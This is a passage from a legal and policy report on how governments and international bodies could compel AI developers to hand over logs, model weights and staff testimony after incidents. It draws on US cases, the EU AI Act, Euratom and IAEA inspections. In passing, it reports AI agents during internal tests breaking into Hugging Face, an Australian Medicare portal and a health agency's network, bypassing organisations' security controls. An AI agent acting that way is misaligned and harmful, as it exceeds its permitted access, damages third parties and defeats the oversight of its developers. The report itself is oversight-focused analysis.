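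*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the leading modern case. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder. The police had never told him he could contact his consulate, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had to review the cases of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans in a similar position. President George W. Bush then instructed state courts to comply.

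The Supreme Court ruled against Medellín by six votes to three, and Texas executed him that August. The Court accepted that the United States had an international obligation to obey the ICJ, but found that American courts could not enforce it. The UN Charter provides that each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions, and the majority read those words as a promise that governments would act, not as an instruction to judges. It pointed out that Congress had passed a statute to make other international decisions enforceable, namely awards in disputes between foreign investors and states. The president could not make the obligation enforceable either, because turning such a treaty into domestic law is a job for Congress.

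Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, argued that it made little sense to look for direct effect in the wording of a treaty among many countries. In Britain no treaty changes domestic law without an act of Parliament, while in the Netherlands some provisions apply directly, so negotiators have little reason to write a clause on the subject that suits American courts. This is a good argument that applies equally to an AI treaty with dozens of members, but the majority rejected it, and drafters who want a treaty to take effect in California would have to follow the majority.

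A clause worded "each party shall ensure that developers produce records" would almost certainly fail the *Medellín* test, because it requires governments to act later. The wording "developers shall produce records on the body's order" would have a better chance, but an American judge would still hesitate to fine a company for breaching it, because courts and scholars generally accept that only Congress can create a crime and because the Senate often approves treaties on condition that they are not self-executing. The dependable course is for Congress to pass the implementing law before the United States ratifies, so that the country does not spend 18 months in breach, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

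### Borrowing an American court

An existing American statute, 28 U.S.C. 1782, helps international bodies without a new treaty. It succeeded the two acts that Congress passed during the sabotage cases. It lets a federal district court order a person who lives or "is found" in its district to testify or produce documents "for use in a proceeding in a foreign or international tribunal". The tribunal or any "interested person", including the parties to the case, can request the order. The statute does not compel anyone to give evidence protected by a legal privilege.

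The court can still refuse the request. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court said judges should weigh whether the person with the evidence is a party to the foreign proceeding, whom the tribunal could order directly to produce it; whether the tribunal would welcome the help; whether the applicant is trying to get round another country's limits on gathering evidence; and whether the request is too intrusive or burdensome. The first factor would favour State C in a claim against State A, because the developer would not be a party.

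The Gambia used the statute against Facebook in 2020. It had accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya at the ICJ, and it asked a court in Washington to order Facebook to hand over material from accounts the company had removed for their links to Myanmar's military. A magistrate judge largely agreed in September 2021, but that December a district judge overturned the order for users' private communications because the Stored Communications Act bars such companies from disclosing them. An AI developer might try the same defence for what users typed to a model, though it would not obviously cover the records of an agent that the developer was running for its own tests.

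In *ZF Automotive US v. Luxshare* (2022), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a tribunal under the statute must be a "governmental or intergovernmental adjudicative body". This excluded the arbitration panels in both cases before the Court. In one, Luxshare, a Hong Kong company, wanted documents in Michigan for a private arbitration in Germany over the purchase of a car-parts business. In the other, a Russian fund wanted documents for its claim against Lithuania, which had taken over a bank in which the fund said it had an interest. A panel set up under an investment treaty between Russia and Lithuania was to decide that claim.

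Lithuania's case is more relevant to an incident body because the arbitration did not qualify even though two states had agreed to it in a treaty. The justices asked whether Russia and Lithuania had meant to give the panel governmental authority. The panel had not existed before the dispute, its members held no official position, and the treaty offered it as one of several options, including ordinary courts.

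An incident body with a permanent office, members chosen by governments and a budget from its member states would probably count as intergovernmental. It would have much more trouble showing that it adjudicates, which means deciding a dispute or someone's legal rights. A body that reports on why an AI agent broke into a hospital network does neither. Its lawyers could point out that a proceeding can qualify at the investigative stage, since Congress amended the statute in 1996 to include "criminal investigations conducted before formal accusation", and the European Commission was still looking into a competition complaint in the *Intel* case. But the Commission would go on to decide whether Intel had broken the law, and a criminal investigation may lead to a trial, while the incident body's inquiry would end in a report.

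So a court would probably reject the incident body's application, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on this exact question. State C might have more success if it applied itself. Under *Intel*, a proceeding need only be "within reasonable contemplation", so if a treaty had set up a standing claims commission with power to decide who pays, State C could ask a California court for the agent's logs while it prepared its claim. Giving the incident body itself the power to award compensation would also help, but developers would then have more reason to fight every request. The simplest remedy would be for Congress to add a few words to the statute to cover international investigative bodies.

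### What American authorities can demand

A developer's home state can compel it to provide information while governments are still discussing an international body. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and at the end of the month he served the company with a subpoena. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the subpoena is part of a broader inquiry into other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. The company said it looked forward to providing the information.

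Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had by then told 100 outside organisations that its models might have affected them. The notices went to organisations whose security controls a model had bypassed, or whose websites or services it might have disrupted. A recipient would know that something had happened, but could not use Bonta's subpoena to find out why.

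The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, followed on 14 October with civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. These work much like subpoenas. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* described the testimony as "before Congress", but this looks like a mistake, because a civil investigative demand can require testimony to the FTC's own staff, whereas Congress issues its own subpoenas.

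Both authorities are investigating whether companies broke American law. The FTC looks for conduct that is unfair or deceptive to consumers, so if it investigates an AI agent's break-in abroad, it will probably ask what the developer had told its customers about safety. Foreign victims cannot choose the questions, and the documents the FTC collects are confidential by law.

The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) give evidence to foreign law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential, and use its compulsory powers to gather evidence for them. The act's definition of such an agency seems wide enough to include an organisation of states with investigative authority. But the foreign investigation must concern fraud, deception or practices much like those the FTC polices. An investigation into why an AI agent went looking for files on a health agency's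 server would be hard to fit into that description. The act is also due to expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews it. Still, Congress has already accepted that an American agency can issue compulsory demands on behalf of foreign investigators.

Subpoenas also help protect employees who give evidence. Duball, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees over claims that they had shared confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed being the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research while those organisations worked on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its trust. Whoever was right, other employees will have noticed the firings, and someone who answers questions under a subpoena has a much better defence against being fired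 for it than someone who volunteers.

### Who asked Sam Altman to come to Canberra

Australia had a stronger interest than most countries in questioning OpenAI because the company's agent had got into the Medicare portal on 18 June. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. Two parliamentary committees then took up the matter, and some press coverage confused the two.

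The Australian Senate's Environment and Communications References Committee, chaired by Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to appear at a hearing in Canberra on 1 October. The committee sent "written requests", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026), although the article's headline could suggest a summons. The Senate's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) shows that the Senate gave the committee the inquiry on 13 May, five weeks before the breach, and that its remit was data centres, energy, water, regulation and "any other related matters".

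Neither Altman nor Amodei attended the Australian Senate hearing on 1 October. OpenAI and Anthropic both said the invitation had come too late, and Anthropic asked for another date, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). OpenAI instead sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to appear before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney on 6 October. Both houses of parliament had set up that committee on 20 August. Pearlman wrote that Altman had declined to appear at the Sydney hearing, but Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, reported that the joint committee had never asked for him.

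The Australian Senate can require people to attend, give evidence and produce documents, and can punish a refusal as contempt, though it seldom uses these powers, according to *Chapter 17* of its manual of practice. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, the penalty can be up to six months in prison or a fine, which for a company can't exceed A$25,000. The Senate can give a committee its power to summon witnesses. By custom, however, committees invite witnesses and summon them "only when the circumstances warrant it", according to the Australian Senate's *Chapter 30*.

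These powers work well enough on people in Australia. In *Alford v Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services* (2018), a judge of the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, dismissed an application by Anthony Alford, a businessman whom the committee wanted to question about franchising. Altman and Amodei, however, live in California. O'Loan (2023) examined the similar powers of the New South Wales parliament and concluded that a committee's summons was highly unlikely to reach a witness outside the state, partly because the 1901 act behind it doesn't explicitly say that it can. Federal powers rest on different law, but a federal summons would be harder to enforce in California, because an American judge has no evident basis for enforcing an Australian senator's summons. Section 1782 wouldn't help, since a parliamentary inquiry doesn't adjudicate anything.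 The committee could have tried to summon Kwon once he had landed in Sydney, though any company that expected this would stop sending people to Australia.

OpenAI apologised to the joint committee, promised to notify victims immediately in future, and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) noted that Kwon also said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting scheme. A company can support future laws while still deciding for itself what to disclose about the past. Even so, the hearing gave Australians a public account from a senior executive that they would not have had if he had not attended.

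Australia's government then began work on its own powers. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks, which asked officials to consider deadlines for reporting incidents but created no duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The same day it proposed standards that would require the most advanced AI companies operating in Australia to report incidents promptly and allow independent evaluation of their models, with a new regulator to enforce them. The joint committee's final report went further, calling for evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access" to their systems (*Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026, a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman). None of this is law yet, and the government has said it expects to introduce legislation early in 2027, according to *From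 patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026).

A law like this would reach foreign developers through their business in Australia, not through their home state. A company that wanted Australian customers or data centres would have to accept the regulator's conditions, perhaps including a duty to produce logs held in California. If it refused, Australia could fine the local business or restrict its services, but could not send officials to collect the logs. The joint committee seems to have recognised this difficulty, because it suggested that companies training their models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of national AI safety institutes. An Australian evaluator would then see what the institute in the developer's own country had obtained and was willing to share.

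## International bodies that can order companies directly

Governments have sometimes let an international body deal with companies directly, without going through a ministry or national court. Some have done this by treaty, agreeing to rules that bind companies inside the member states. Others have relied on a contract or licence in which a company accepts inspection in return for something it wants.

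### Coal, steel and uranium

In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community under a High Authority whose members took no instructions from governments. Article 47 of the treaty allowed the High Authority to obtain the information it needed for its tasks and to carry out checks. A firm that evaded an order, or knowingly gave false information, risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

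Article 86 gave the High Authority's inspectors the same powers in each country as that country's own tax officials. The drafters didn't have to agree on new inspection powers, because each member's tax officials already had powers it was familiar with. States could do something similar for AI by giving an incident body's staff the same powers in each country as that country's air accident investigators.

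In the early 1960s, some Italian steelmakers refused to give the High Authority their electricity bills. The High Authority charged a levy on scrap metal and suspected the firms of under-reporting how much they used. It demanded the bills because the power an electric furnace consumes gives a fair idea of how much metal it has melted. It penalised the firms for refusing, and the Community's Court of Justice rejected their appeal in 1962. An AI investigator might similarly use a developer's cloud bills to check how long an agent had been running.

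The same six countries went further in 1957 with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, whose inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. Article 81 of its treaty gives them access at all times to places and data, and to the people who work with the material, as far as their checks require. The European Commission has to consult a government only before an inspector's first assignment in its country. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and the president has three days to decide. The state must then make sure the inspectors get in.

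Under Article 82, the inspectors report violations to the Commission, which can direct the state to end them. Article 83 lets the Commission punish the firm with a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside administrators, or the removal of its nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission put the German plant of Advanced Nuclear Fuels under administration because it had sent uranium to the United States without the required notice, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1993. Access to people is the closest these treaties come to a power to compel testimony, but the penalties apply to firms, so Article 83 doesn't punish a technician who refuses to answer an inspector.

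The six founding states were more cautious in the treaty on the European Economic Community, signed on the same day as the Euratom treaty. Its general clause on information, now Article 337 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, lets the Commission collect any information and carry out any checks that its tasks require, but only within limits and under conditions set by the Council, which represents the member governments. So the Commission can't fine a company for ignoring a letter that cites only Article 337. It needs a law that sets out the duty to answer and the penalty for not answering.

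The EU can bind companies directly because its Parliament and Council adopt regulations that apply in every member state without national implementing laws. A new incident body would have no such legislature.

### What the Commission can demand after an AI incident

The AI Act of 2024, one of these regulations, makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It puts extra duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Suppose State C, whose health agency the agent broke into, belongs to the EU, and the developer in State A sells the agent's model there.

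The developer would first have to consider whether it must report the incident under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under a voluntary code of practice, signatories send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The reports should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Because the developer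 writes these reports itself, the Commission would want to check them.

The European Commission can require developers to produce records through a request for information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. The request can cover the technical documentation that the Act makes developers keep, and any further information the Commission needs to assess whether the developer has complied with the Act. It must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer has to supply and by when, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Lawyers may answer for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

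The Commission may ask about compliance, not simply about what happened, so officials who wanted to know why the agent went looking for files would have to connect their questions to a duty in the Act. This shouldn't be hard for the most capable models, since Article 55 also requires their developers to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and keep them secure. A developer of a less capable model could more easily argue that a question was irrelevant.

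If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. *Article 92* of the Act also allows tests to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The article mentions access through the developer's programming interface and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, goes much further. It lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

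METR had none of these rights when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and could not run the model behind most of the attacking agents. If the Act covered that model, the Commission could have demanded its weights. When choosing outside evaluators, the Commission must also consider any contract they have had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months, so the free model use that METR accepted from OpenAI would count against its independence.

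The Commission's powers reach most of the evidence an investigator would want, with a large gap at the end:

| Evidence | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Agent logs and reasoning transcripts | Demand them from the developer under Article 91, if they bear on compliance. The article doesn't cover a separate cloud company |
| Training and test records | Demand them under Article 91, since much of this belongs to the documentation a developer must keep |
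| The model version involved | Demand access under Article 92, if the developer still has it |
| Internal messages | Demand them under Article 91, subject to the limits on self-incrimination that the Court of Justice set in *Orkem* (1989) |
| Staff testimony | No power to compel it in an investigation of a model |

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, more than sixty years of the $25,000 daily penalty for blocking a chemical weapons inspection in the United States. Article 101 mentions daily penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but it does not give the Commission the power to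 impose them. A fine of this size may be enough to make a company comply, but daily penalties work better on one that would rather pay once than hand over its transcripts.

The Act also gives the developer the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. The Commission must give reasons for a measure and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to comment before taking it. Before imposing a fine, it must also send the developer its preliminary findings, provide access to the documents behind them, and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can then cancel, lower or raise the fine.

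These steps could take many months. If the risk of serious damage is urgent and the Commission has prima facie evidence that the developer broke the Act, it can order interim measures at once, including keeping the model off the market. Because these measures require at least a provisional finding of infringement, the Commission could not use them just to preserve evidence while it worked out what had gone wrong.

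### Whether an engineer has to answer

Articles 91 and 92 require the company to respond through the people who legally represent it. The Commission could ask the company who approved the agent's run, and fine it for a misleading answer. But it could not choose which engineer answered, ask her follow-up questions, or hear her account if it differed from her employer's.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, gave the AI Office stronger powers over some AI systems, the products that companies build on models. These include systems that a developer builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border management.

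For the systems it does supervise, officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, ask staff for oral or written explanations and record their answers, according to *Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They can also order the company to keep data they expect to need. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help and can call the police, although some countries' laws may require a judge to approve the inspection.

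This is still weaker than a subpoena. Officials can question staff only about the subject of the inspection, and Article 75a sets no penalty for an employee who stays silent. The article also covers only premises inside the EU, so a developer with a sales office in Dublin and its researchers in San Francisco could open the Dublin office and offer inspectors people who knew very little. Even EU competition officials, whose powers are decades older, need a person's consent to interview them formally outside an inspection.

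### Developers outside the EU

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The Commission can therefore write to the representative, who probably won't have the agent's logs.

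If an American developer refused to pay a fine, the Commission could use national courts in the EU to collect it from any assets the company had there. American courts generally don't collect fines for foreign regulators. A developer with few European assets would probably worry more about losing European customers, because the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it or have it recalled in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A developer that has never sold anything in Europe has much less reason to reply to the Commission, even if its AI agent has broken into a European hospital's computer systems.

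The Act also has a gap for unreleased models, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a developer in that position could argue that the Commission has no right to its transcripts. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab 48 reported. The Commission could also argue that a developer with other models on the market must show it can control what it is testing. Both of the Commission's arguments are reasonable, but a developer with enough at stake would challenge them in court. This gap is serious because developers usually run their newest and least understood agents internally first.

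A non-EU State C could not make the Commission investigate on its behalf or disclose the findings. The Act restricts how the Commission uses the information it collects, and a treaty setting up an incident body would not change that. The EU would have to legislate to share its powers.

### The first four months

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and it found Anthropic harder to deal with than OpenAI, according to The Decoder. At the end of July, EU officials said that both companies had told them about the summer's security incidents before making the incidents public, Euronext reported. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

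The Commission's powers over model developers began on 2 August. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them by 26 August, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right. Virkkunen confirmed the requests but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

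According to Mondaq, there were two kinds of requests. One set, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks, covered copyright. The widely reported figure of 30 therefore mostly reflects a dispute over copyright.

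Lawyers also have reason to ask whether the requests were binding. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, notes that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can't lie if it replies. It has to answer only if the Commission makes a formal decision. Article 75a copies this distinction for AI systems, but Article 91, which covers models, requires the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 provides a fine for failing to comply. Mondaq calls the August requests legally binding, and the Act's text supports that despite the title. A developer could still argue that a title borrowed from competition law led it to think a reply was voluntary. The Commission could easily avoid this argument by citing the fine for silence in every request, although Article 91 only obliges it to mention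 fines for bad answers.

The Commission also wants to test models itself. Etailment, citing Heise, reported that in September the Commission was building secure test environments for the most advanced models and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. By 11 October it was reviewing the replies to its August requests.

In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. An incident body would ask similar questions, and no other authority outside the United States can put them to the two companies backed by a fine of this size.

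That month researchers and campaign groups wrote to EU leaders, urging them to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They complained that the Act's toughest duties rest on developers' own declarations. Their complaint has merit, because the Commission has so far mostly asked developers to describe their own conduct and does not yet seem to have used its right to access a model and check.

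### Inspection as the price of a contract

Companies must accept inspection before they can explore the deep seabed. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts seabed minerals beyond national waters under the International Seabed Authority. A company can explore for them only if a member state sponsors it and it signs a contract with the Authority. The contract gives the company exclusive rights to an area for 15 years.

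The contracts' standard clauses require the company to let the Authority's inspectors board its vessels and installations, examine logs, records, equipment and data, and have access to staff. The Authority's council can impose financial penalties, and it can suspend or end the contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations. These duties don't need a national law to create them, because the company agreed to them when it signed. The Authority has relied mainly on the companies' annual reports, so the inspection clause has had little testing.

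The arrangement depends on the company having no other way to get permission to mine. The United States never joined the convention, and a 1980 American law allows the government to license seabed mining itself. In April 2025 the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose other subsidiaries held exploration contracts with the Authority, applied for a permit under that law. That July, the Authority's council responded by asking its legal and technical commission to check whether contractors were complying with their contracts. The Authority could threaten those contracts, but it had no power over an American permit.

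The World Bank has used contractual inspection far more. Companies that bid for contracts it finances must let the Bank, or auditors it chooses, inspect their accounts and records relating to the bid and the work. If a company bribes an official, destroys evidence or deliberately blocks an audit, the Bank can debar it from future contracts, though it can't search offices or fine anyone. Since 2010, the World Bank and four regional development banks have generally applied one another's debarments of more than a year, so a company can lose work in most of the developing world at once. Paul Volcker's committee had no inspection clause when it asked AWB for its internal messages.

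In 2013 the World Bank debarred a subsidiary of the Canadian engineering group SNC-Lavalin, along with more than 100 of its affiliates, for ten years. The company accepted the penalty in a settlement over alleged misconduct involving a bridge in Bangladesh and a project in Cambodia. Canadian prosecutors charged several people over the bridge, but in 2017 a judge acquitted the last three after excluding wiretap evidence. The Bank needs only to find misconduct more likely than not, a much lower standard than a criminal court's. A company can therefore lose a great deal on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction, which makes debarment a strong threat.

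### What a developer might want enough

An AI incident body could write similar clauses requiring developers to keep agent logs and retired model versions for a fixed period, produce transcripts on demand, and make staff available for interview. A company could discipline an employee who refused to take part, but nobody could jail her, and former employees would have no obligation to the body. A developer would sign only in return for something it could not easily get elsewhere. Market access, government contracts and data centres all seem possible incentives.

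Market access is the most valuable of these. Several countries could each pass a law that lets a developer sell advanced models only if it has signed an agreement with the incident body. Such an agreement could reach further than the AI Act, because the developer could consent to interviews in California and to questions about incidents anywhere, including during internal tests. Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris principles could be developed into such a law. A developer might decide the market isn't worth it and withhold its best models, so the countries would need to be large or numerous enough that few developers would be willing to leave.

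Governments could start more easily with purchasing, since a health ministry can change its contracts without a new treaty. They could share a list of developers that had refused to cooperate and stop buying from them, as the development banks do. Their contract clause on records would have to be broader than the World Bank's, which covers records of the contract. The agent that broke into State C's health agency was not working for State C, so a clause limited to the contract would not have covered it. The developer's largest customer may also be its home state, which has the least reason to join a boycott.

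Data centres would give State B some influence. It could make inspection by the incident body a condition of the cloud company's operating licence, and the cloud company would then have to put the same condition in its contracts with developers. The body could then get the machine and network logs, and perhaps the weights of a model still running there. The cloud company would probably accept, because data centres are expensive and slow to move. But the developer could run its next agent in a country that didn't require inspection, much as The Metals Company turned to Washington.

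## Inspection treaties and Security Council mandates

Nearly every state has joined arms control treaties, so there are few places to escape inspection. But member governments kept some control over what inspectors see. The UN Security Council has occasionally sent investigators into a state on terms that, at least on paper, left the state no such control.

### Routine and special nuclear inspections

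The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires each of these states to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153.

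In a routine inspection under paragraph 72, inspectors check that a state's reports match its records and that its nuclear material is where the state says it is. They can examine the records, take their own measurements and obtain duplicate samples. But they can go only to "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on in advance, and they normally give between one day's and one week's notice. The state can reject individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the rest, and inspectors may not give orders to a plant's staff.

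The agreement also requires the state to ensure that its plants keep the records inspectors will need. But the agreed points and records are less useful when something unexpected has happened.

For those cases, INFCIRC/153 provides for special inspections. Under paragraph 73, the agency may make one if it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate. This falls short of a power to compel, because paragraph 77 requires the agency to consult the state first and gives it access to extra places or information only "in agreement with the State". If they can't agree, the dispute can go to arbitration. In urgent cases, the agency's board of 35 governments can call on the state to act without waiting for the arbitrators. If the state still refuses, the board can report it to the Security Council.

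The agency tried this with North Korea in 1993. North Korea had declared one small batch of plutonium, but the agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from the separation. In February Hans Blix, the agency's director general, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme. The board gave North Korea a month to admit the inspectors, and on 12 March the country announced that it was leaving the NPT.

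The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country that May to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and a 1994 deal with the United States postponed the inspection, which never took place. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Romania is the only state to have had a special inspection, which it requested itself in 1992 to clarify what the previous regime had done. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) didn't need the procedure in South Korea or Libya because both cooperated. The institute thought a special inspection was warranted in Syria, at a site destroyed in 2007 in a reported Israeli air strike, but the IAEA never asked for one. Special inspections depend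 on the state's agreement, so they work best in states that would probably have cooperated anyway.

### What the Additional Protocol added

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that annual visits to the country's declared plants had hardly detected, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2017). The IAEA wanted to look for undeclared material at other sites too, but its members disagreed about whether their existing agreements allowed that. *Strengthening nuclear safeguards extended implementation provisions* (1996) records that some states thought the agreements did not cover access to places outside their declared nuclear work.

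The agency began at once on the measures it thought its existing authority covered, and its board asked in 1995 for a new legal text to cover the rest, according to a former IAEA lawyer in an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. The result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours if they are already on the site. The protocol is voluntary, and 148 countries had signed it by 2017.

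Lawyers still disagree about whether the IAEA needed the Additional Protocol. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argued that INFCIRC/153 already allowed the agency to search for undeclared material, because safeguards apply to "all" the material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, rejected that reading and noted that many states had never accepted it. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), on the same blog, said that board decisions between 1991 and 1997 gave some support to the wider reading, but that the protocol's existence suggested otherwise, at least politically. An AI incident body would face the same problem if it asked its members for a protocol with a subpoena clause, because it would then find it hard to argue that it had always had the power.

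### Interviews the IAEA could not insist on

Neither INFCIRC/153 nor the Additional Protocol lets the IAEA force anyone to be interviewed. INFCIRC/153 lists records, measurements, samples, seals and surveillance equipment, but gives inspectors no right to question staff. Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Tehran, pointed out that the Additional Protocol doesn't specifically provide for interviewing scientists.

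The agency's Statute, its founding treaty, is broader. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data and to any person" whose job involves the relevant material or equipment, which is close to what Euratom's inspectors have. Goldschmidt (2008), who had run the agency's safeguards department, argued in *IAEA Safeguards* that the safeguards agreements can't override this clause, but admitted that agency staff had not felt able to use it. They had some reason for this, because Article XII gives these rights only "to the extent relevant" to the arrangement with each state, and that arrangement is a safeguards agreement that leaves out interviews. Even on Goldschmidt's reading, the state would only have to let inspectors meet the scientist, who could still decline to answer.

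In 2005 the IAEA told its board that it needed access to individuals in Iran beyond what the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol required. The board asked Iran to grant that access in 2006, but, as Goldschmidt notes, such a request doesn't bind a state unless the Security Council backs it. The agency particularly wanted to question Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, an officer suspected of having run a weapons programme. By 2015 Iran had refused to allow this for five years, according to The Washington Times (2015), and that December the agency closed its inquiry into the programme without interviewing him.

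### Iran since June 2025

Iran has since shut inspectors out of most of its declared plants as well. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, after years of inquiries into undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated in November, on the day the board passed another resolution criticizing Iran.

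According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, inspectors had just visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but Iran had given them no access to any other declared facility in that reporting period and no information about the others. They could not verify the size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, which before the bombing included 440.9 kg close to weapons grade, and didn't know the exact location of one of Iran's declared enrichment plants. Satellite images showed vehicles around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of this uranium, and the agency asked to visit. Iran replied that the attacks, and the threat of more, had made normal inspections "legally untenable".

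Iran's objection has some force, because the United States and Israel had bombed the sites and attacked again in February 2026. But under paragraph 76 of the model agreement, a state that needs to limit access because of unusual circumstances must promptly arrange with the agency how inspectors can still do their job, and Iran cancelled the arrangement it had made.

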